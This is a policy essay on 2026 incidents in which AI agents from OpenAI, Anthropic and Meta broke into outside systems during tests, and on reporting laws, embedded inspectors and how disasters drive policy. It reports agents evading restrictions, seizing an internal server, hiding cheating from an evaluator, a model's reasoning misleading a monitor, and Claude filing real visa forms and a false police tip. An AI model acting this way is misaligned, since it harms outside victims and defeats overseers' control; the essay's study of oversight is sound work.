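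OpenAI's alarms had worked, but the people who saw the alerts did not recognise what they meant, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Almost eight weeks passed between the team's observation in May and the day OpenAI connected its models to the break-in. OpenAI lost most of that time, which it could have used to adapt, because its staff had not yet understood the evidence.

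The signs look more obvious in hindsight than they would have to an on-call engineer, who has to judge many alerts that turn out to be harmless. But OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. In the company's first public account, reported by Fortune in early August, its researchers said the agents had exchanged messages before the break-in without the company's knowledge. By the end of the month, it was clear that some employees had known about the messages.

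### Anthropic and Meta look at their own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up at Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had left the connection open.

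In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the roughly one hour it was available. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

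The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and they found out because Anthropic had looked for such incidents. Claude had affected people outside the laboratory, as OpenAI's models had, but in these cases that was not enough to produce a warning.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and finding no further incidents as severe.

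By then Anthropic had also changed its view of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it may have been luck, because the model usually continued its attack when researchers repeated the experiment.

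Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, neither of which it regards as a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other or tried to hide evidence. Its pre-release tests had not revealed that the problem was this severe. The more worrying interpretation took another six weeks of work to reach, so anyone who relied on the July account would have been too reassured.

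Meta's case became public when Mann, citing unnamed sources, reported in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta issued its statement afterwards, according to Shepparton News. CTV News reports that Meta, too, blamed a faulty set-up by Irregular. Because one supplier's errors contributed to both the Anthropic and Meta incidents, they are not independent evidence of how often laboratories lose control of their tests.

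On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs. Those actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time but no longer does.

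### Visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

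Some of the forms were applications for US visas. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete applications to the State Department after the practice websites they were supposed to use failed to load. They submitted one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the department had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them.

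Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page was about the murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing somebody "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions had forbidden Claude to create accounts or enter personal data but had not ruled out submitting forms.

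The website marked the tip as spam, so it did not reach an investigator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

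Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so customers could have seen it do something similar, but only if they had given it the same odd task and noticed what it submitted.

### How long the warnings took

| Case (all dates 2026) | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Of the break-in by 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Of the break-in on 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 21 July |
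| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October, without the agency's name |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

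Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company noticed anything. It told the first victims within three days of finding the July incidents, and the public three days later. The police in Philadelphia did not hear about the tip for 81 days, but the public heard two days after they did. The quickest warning came from Hugging Face, a technology company that watches its own systems closely.

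At the current pace of AI progress, a few months' delay may still leave time to act. If automated research made progress much faster, a model responsible for a break-in like the one in January would be largely obsolete by the time anyone studied the incident.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. Internal warnings should work this way, without anyone outside the company having to suffer a loss first.

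Two months earlier, OpenAI had reacted quite differently to warnings that stayed inside the company. Agents had taken control of an internal server in late June. Responders discovered this in early July, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model only on 25 July, after the break-in had become public. July's events may have made the company more cautious, in which case its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was partly a result of the earlier harm to an outsider.

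The public learned that OpenAI had held the model back, but could not examine it. By November OpenAI was selling its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can test Astra as much as they like, but they cannot compare it with the withheld model to check whether OpenAI fixed the fault or only made it harder to detect.

A cancelled release is also hard to hide, because business customers and cloud companies are usually preparing for it. Nobody outside OpenAI would have been waiting for a research model that it never meant to sell, so the company could have quietly stopped using one.

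### Warnings that customers might never have had

These events are some evidence against the fourth premise. Models being run by their developers or by outside testers produced some of the most specific public evidence so far about how AI agents can go wrong, and other companies used it. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. Within three weeks of Hugging Face's first post, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged break-ins by their models.

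Broad deployment might not have revealed the same behaviour, because products have safeguards that these tests lacked. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculated that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products, but if they are roughly right, customers would have been much safer using these models and would have learned less about how the models behave without safeguards.

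A company that automates its research may want to place fewer restrictions on its internal agents than on its customers' agents, since safeguards can slow them down. Problems that are rare in the product could then be common in the laboratory, so a good record with millions of customers would be poor evidence that the internal agents are under control.

Anthropic's conduct also suggests that laboratories will not necessarily keep quiet about such incidents. The company published the incidents within a week of finding them, released a transcript of the one it found most worrying, and later corrected its account in a way that made it look worse. The first victims had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have avoided publicity for some time, whatever the law required.

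### What would have stayed inside

The case for the fourth premise starts with incidents in the months before 16 July. Claude broke into one organisation's systems in January and another's by April. OpenAI's agents evaded internet restrictions in May and seized control of an internal server in June. The public knew about none of these incidents until Hugging Face reported that it had been attacked.

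Two incidents at OpenAI were fairly similar, but only one had an outside victim. In both, agents got round their restrictions, shared what they had learned and gained unauthorized access. After the internal compromise, OpenAI repaired the server, told the software's supplier about the flaw, and resumed testing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it shut down the research model, brought in METR, Redwood Research (an AI safety research group) and the security company CrowdStrike, and published a long technical report.

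If the restrictions imposed in early July had held, the supplier could still have fixed its software, but its other customers would have had no particular reason to suspect that AI agents had found the flaw. OpenAI might have described the episode voluntarily, perhaps in a paper on cheating during tests, but it would have had no victim to answer to and no journalists asking what had happened.

Some of the most important behaviour described in the technical report harmed nobody outside the company. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. It also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide the cheating from an evaluator. The models had written about these attempts openly in their reasoning, which made the attempts easier to find. This is direct evidence of deception, and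 it became public because the same models had also broken into another company.

Contained events do sometimes become public. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that models had exploited errors in the set-up of its internal test environments without compromising anything outside them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the same post also disclosed a temporary pause in some training. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and a disclosure about GPT-6.1 Astra followed. But all of these disclosures came after July, when the companies knew that journalists and officials were watching, so they are weak evidence of what a laboratory would volunteer in a year without a scandal.

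The companies also differed in how much choice they had about disclosure. The victim in OpenAI's case was already investigating, and Meta was responding to a press report. Britain's AI Security Institute had found its case through its own tests. Only Anthropic's reports of July, September and October are good examples of a developer disclosing effects that outsiders had overlooked. They show that a laboratory can be candid, but not that another laboratory would do the same, or that Anthropic would do so again if the finding threatened a more valuable project.

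### The incidents that nobody can count

An incident enters the public record only if people notice and report it. The number of known incidents therefore depends as much on how hard people looked as on how often models misbehave. Anthropic had no known break-ins on 22 July, three by 24 July and four in August, although all four had happened before it began to search. A company that never searched its records could truthfully say it knew of none, and would look safer than Anthropic in a comparison of incident counts.

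Incident rates can also mislead. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review produced the July incidents, or about one in 23,500. In the British test, the figure was nine out of 43, or about one in five. The tests were too different to compare, because the British institute had given one model open internet access, whereas most of the runs that Anthropic reviewed probably never reached the real internet. Neither rate measures how often an agent doing ordinary research would break a rule.

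The break-ins also all came from hacking tests, which instruct a model to attack something. If the internet connection is left open by mistake, the model may well attack an outsider. Faked experiments and tampered training data don't damage outsiders' servers, so the public incidents don't show whether such behaviour was much rarer than hacking in 2026 or just as common and mostly undiscovered.

The missing cases may include serious ones. Anthropic checked whether a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught its three main incidents. The monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

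Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence that it has not overlooked many more break-ins. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which suggests it would probably have found similar ones. Because it looked for internet access, it was a much weaker check for anything a model might have done within the company's own computers.

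## Reporting rules and outside inspection of AI laboratories

Anthropic voluntarily searched its records for break-ins and published what it found. A law could require every developer to do both, and outside inspectors could do some of the searching. Either measure would restore part of the feedback that a laboratory loses when its newest systems have no customers.

### Checking models only at release

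A week after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Toner (2026) argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that governments were checking AI systems at the wrong moment. The White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before a company widely released a leading model. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought this was sensible for products but left out the period when a company is the only user of its newest system. Regulators oversee what happens inside chemical plants as well as what the plants sell, and she thought AI companies needed similar oversight.

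She first proposes running the existing pre-release tests on the best model inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Outsiders would then hear about systems like the research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in. More testing also has a risk, since that model escaped during a routine test of its hacking ability.

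Toner also claimed that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public, or even a government body, to the break-in. She was right about the public. American state rules would not have required alerting a government body either, but European Union rules probably would have.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. The text of the law, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

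1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

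A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

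A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California officials said it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

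The clause on deception comes closest to covering OpenAI's case, in which models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed these tests to measure hacking rather than deception. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

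SB 53 covers more of what happens inside laboratories than Toner's article suggests. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in a published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

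The public sees much less, because the internal-use summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so a model that always stays in-house never needs one. From January 2027 the emergency office will produce an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information.

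New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in July 2026. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, a report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

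*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this kind of law as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose some of the results, and gives officials a basis for checking on them. But the approach depends on the state receiving enough information about serious incidents, and the paper says California still has work to do on that. OpenAI itself wanted the state to strengthen the law after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

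### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

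Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code adds reporting deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, contradicts Toner and concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Herbosch adds that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason to share that concern is that the Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, was already public, but if the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

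It is also unclear which incidents count as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not formally report a later security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that by October the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

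Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in these cases. OpenAI told the public a day after it connected its models to the break-in, sooner than any of these laws would have required. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in by Claude, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic detected it only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police heard in early October, so a report made immediately on detection would have reached them at most a couple of weeks sooner.

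### Rules that wait for harm

Most of these duties begin only after somebody has suffered harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in both SB 53 and the EU AI Act as they stood in April 2026. SB 53's clause on deception was the only trigger it found that clearly applies without confirmed harm, though the EU's category of fundamental rights is a partial exception.

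A developer often sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company may find the theft in its logs, but any injury will happen later and elsewhere, and the people who see it may not know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. International health rules already work this way for some diseases, such as smallpox, which a country must report after a single case without waiting to see whether it spreads.

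The researchers then built their own flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten documented incidents, checking whether it would have flagged each one, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. The flowchart classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

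The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as the state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image would have fallen below the severity threshold, and the case escalated only because the flowchart allows assessors to group related incidents. EU rules for banks require similar grouping when computer failures share a cause, but SB 53 has no such provision. A laboratory could have the same problem with an agent that breaks a small rule in one run out of ten thousand, because no single run would seem worth reporting even if the pattern was alarming.

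The tests covered ten cases, involved a good deal of judgment, and measured the performance of the flowchart rather than the laws, so they cannot show how many incidents the laws would miss. But the flowchart shows that a rule can work without a harm threshold. Under the flowchart, a developer's loss of control is grounds for immediate escalation, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified before anyone had assessed the damage.

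### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its definitions cover events inside a laboratory even if they harm nobody. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

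A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the controls, security measures, or explicit or implicit policies that its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. Actions count as instructed if an attacker directs them, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. A near miss is an event that does not become a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

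Under this definition, the June takeover of OpenAI's internal server by the company's own agents would count as a control incident even if the same models had never touched Hugging Face. An agent's tampering with its successor's training data would also count. Hoefer thinks Claude's visa applications fit as well, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The false tip to the police is harder to classify because Claude's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. A reviewer would have to argue that inventing a witness broke an implicit rule.

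Several of the ten practices in the guidance address weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict the agents' network access, and expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors often. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

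All ten are voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. A week earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the disclosure process. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

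| Rule | What triggers a report | Must harm come first? | Who hears, and when | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | The state emergency office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, under a law similar to California's | Probably in most cases, as in California | A state office within 72 hours | Yes |
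| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | Usually | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | Unclear for models that never reach the market |
| Federal guidance | A control incident, with near misses defined separately | No | Affected parties, the government and the public, all voluntarily | Yes |

California could give the federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 allows the emergency office to accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the document would then violate state law if it failed to meet those standards.

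### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports its own failure bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds a similar problem with preparing for emergencies. Companies pay for the preparation and lose some freedom of action, but everyone shares the safety benefits.

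The risk of lawsuits can also discourage companies from reporting incidents in detail. Hoefer points out that a useful incident report explains which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had already published a long account of the warning signs its staff had missed. Even if the state doesn't rely on that account, lawyers at other companies now have a reason to advise shorter ones.

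Not reporting an attack is also risky, since the victim may trace it, as Hugging Face might have done. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to discourage reporting most when an incident stays inside the company, where no outsider is watching.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends experimenting with safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. Protecting a company from all liability in return for a prompt report would let a careless developer escape liability by confessing and leave its victims to pay for the damage, but very limited protection would not make companies more candid. One compromise would be to bar the report itself from being used in court while still allowing investigation of the company's logs and the harm it caused.

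California's current rules are nearly the opposite of what would encourage laboratories to report incidents candidly. Journalists cannot obtain incident reports through a public records request, but SB 53 allows the attorney general, who brought the case against OpenAI, to share them with other parts of government.

GovAI would also extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and the developer would have to make a plan to fix the failure, which someone would check it had carried out. According to the brief, OpenAI's notice to the EU triggered no requirement for an outside investigation or for routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

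Investigations also depend on developers keeping evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. California's SB 53 requires a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI could reconstruct its agents' actions back to May because it still had the records. If a company deleted its logs every month, it could file an honest report, but nobody could learn much from it.

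Even after a good report, organizing a response takes time. Mengesha proposes that laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies file plans in advance for specified scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Each organization would state what would make it act and what it would do. Officials could then spend less of the lead time finding out what the other organizations intended to do.

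### Inspectors inside the companies

An inspector with access to a laboratory's records can look for problems that the company has missed or prefers not to report. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It likened them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, a model Toner had suggested in July. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

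OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study the inner workings of AI models (the non-profit Transluce and the company Goodfire). They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with banks overstates how independent AI inspectors are. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. Illinois has gone further by legally requiring annual independent audits, according to LaRoche. A yearly audit might still miss several generations of models if progress sped up.

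METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows what this access can add. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

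This judgment rested partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have agreed with its conclusion and still been wrong about why the risk was low. The reason matters because good monitoring might keep working as models improve, at least for a while, but safety that depends on models being weak disappears as they get stronger.

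The public knows from the review that the examples exist and roughly how METR judged them, but it cannot check whether METR was too harsh or too lenient. The risk review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made as much progress in those months as it would have made in half a year at the old pace.

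METR depends on the companies for access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them, though its blunt verdict on the risk report suggests this has not happened so far. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

### Which feedback channels come back

Independent research has recovered the most. A year earlier, few outsiders could study an unreleased model in any depth. Several organisations now can, with access to internal records that customers never see. But very few people do this work. Kokotajlo wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to test internal models, and Anthropic has given six people the fullest access.

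Competitors can learn from each other's failures when companies publish them. OpenAI's announcement, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The federal guidance encourages publication, but no American rule in force requires it. Insurers could use incident data to estimate risks, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's anonymised totals will be of limited help, because an insurer needs to know which developer had the incidents before charging that developer more.

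The new rules do little for journalists, who still depend on leaks and on what companies or inspectors choose to publish. The rules let a state attorney general bring some cases to court, but IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, notes that the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

Reporting rules and outside inspection do not replace what society learns from customers' losses and ordinary users' experience when AI is broadly deployed. Toner's quarterly tests would come closest, because they would expose internal models to a wider range of tasks. But testers mostly check for problems they already suspect, while millions of users make requests that no tester would think of.

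Inspectors may detect deception inside a laboratory better than users could. For example, METR's staff could find evidence of a faked experiment in Anthropic's records if the company had kept the records and let METR see them.

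## When a warning leads to action

The third premise of the argument is that institutions would act in time on a warning, such as METR's staff finding a faked experiment. Research on earlier disasters gives this premise only limited support. A shocking event can make possible a policy that seemed hopeless a month before, but many such events change very little.

### Problems, proposals and politics

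In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known explanation of this pattern, which he developed from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, policymaking consists of three "streams". In the problem stream, many issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, people develop proposals. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the public mood is. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, and it usually closes soon.

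Suppose a member of parliament has spent two years drafting a law that would let inspectors into AI laboratories. Her colleagues agree that it is well written but do nothing with it. Then an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, and for a few weeks every minister wants to announce something. She can offer them a finished text, which officials would otherwise need months to write. By then, the ministers might be busy with another crisis, such as a bank failure. But if a majority in parliament opposed the law, she would still lose the vote after a debate.

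Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", which Rauchfleisch and colleagues applied to ChatGPT's launch. The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the term more precise in *After Disaster* (1997), where he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

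The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska is Birkland's clearest example of a disaster that led to policy change. Public outrage at the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. When an issue is that divisive, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for policy change, and that one is more likely to arise as experience with a problem accumulates.

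Birkland has since become more cautious about his theory. In the 2019 conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he writes that his early work implied that events teach people about the "real" problem. He now thinks that a large event often becomes a symbol, and that each side gives it whatever meaning suits its aims. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create a policy by itself. Opponents of reform can also try to delay it until the alarm fades and people notice the costs.

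### Four earlier warnings

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 with a cooling failure that operators' mistakes made worse. About 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. A presidential commission's report led to major reforms at the federal nuclear regulator, particularly in operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded an institute, INPO, which inspected plants and compared their results, so badly run plants came under pressure from the others. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules but did not negotiate a treaty. The accident had harmed no other country, and American regulators could fix the faults it revealed.

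The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an answer. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions. One requires countries to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other covers emergency help.

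They could move this fast largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. The UN convention on the law of the sea had taken nine years to negotiate, though it was far more complicated. Plant operators also set up a worldwide association modelled on INPO, so the American response to Three Mile Island proved useful abroad seven years later. But the two conventions mostly cover what governments must do after an accident, and they do not restrict nuclear power.

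The ozone layer is the most encouraging case and the most disputed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry fought regulation for the next decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

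UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. UKRI is Britain's public research funder and has an interest in showing that research is useful. Richard Benedick (2005), the protocol's chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that it was "not a response to harmful developments or events" but preventive action against dangers that were still theoretical.

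The dates partly support him. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts that 28 countries had met in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the discovery was published, and given the UN's environment programme the power to start negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had also developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, which turned it from a powerful opponent of regulation into a supporter. The ozone hole probably sped up a process that was already under way.

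COVID-19 did far more harm than the other three but has led to much less preparation than its death toll justifies. The official death toll is over 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 to 36 million. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, the United States is not taking part, and the negotiators left some questions about sharing pathogen samples unresolved. Governments have also done little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings.

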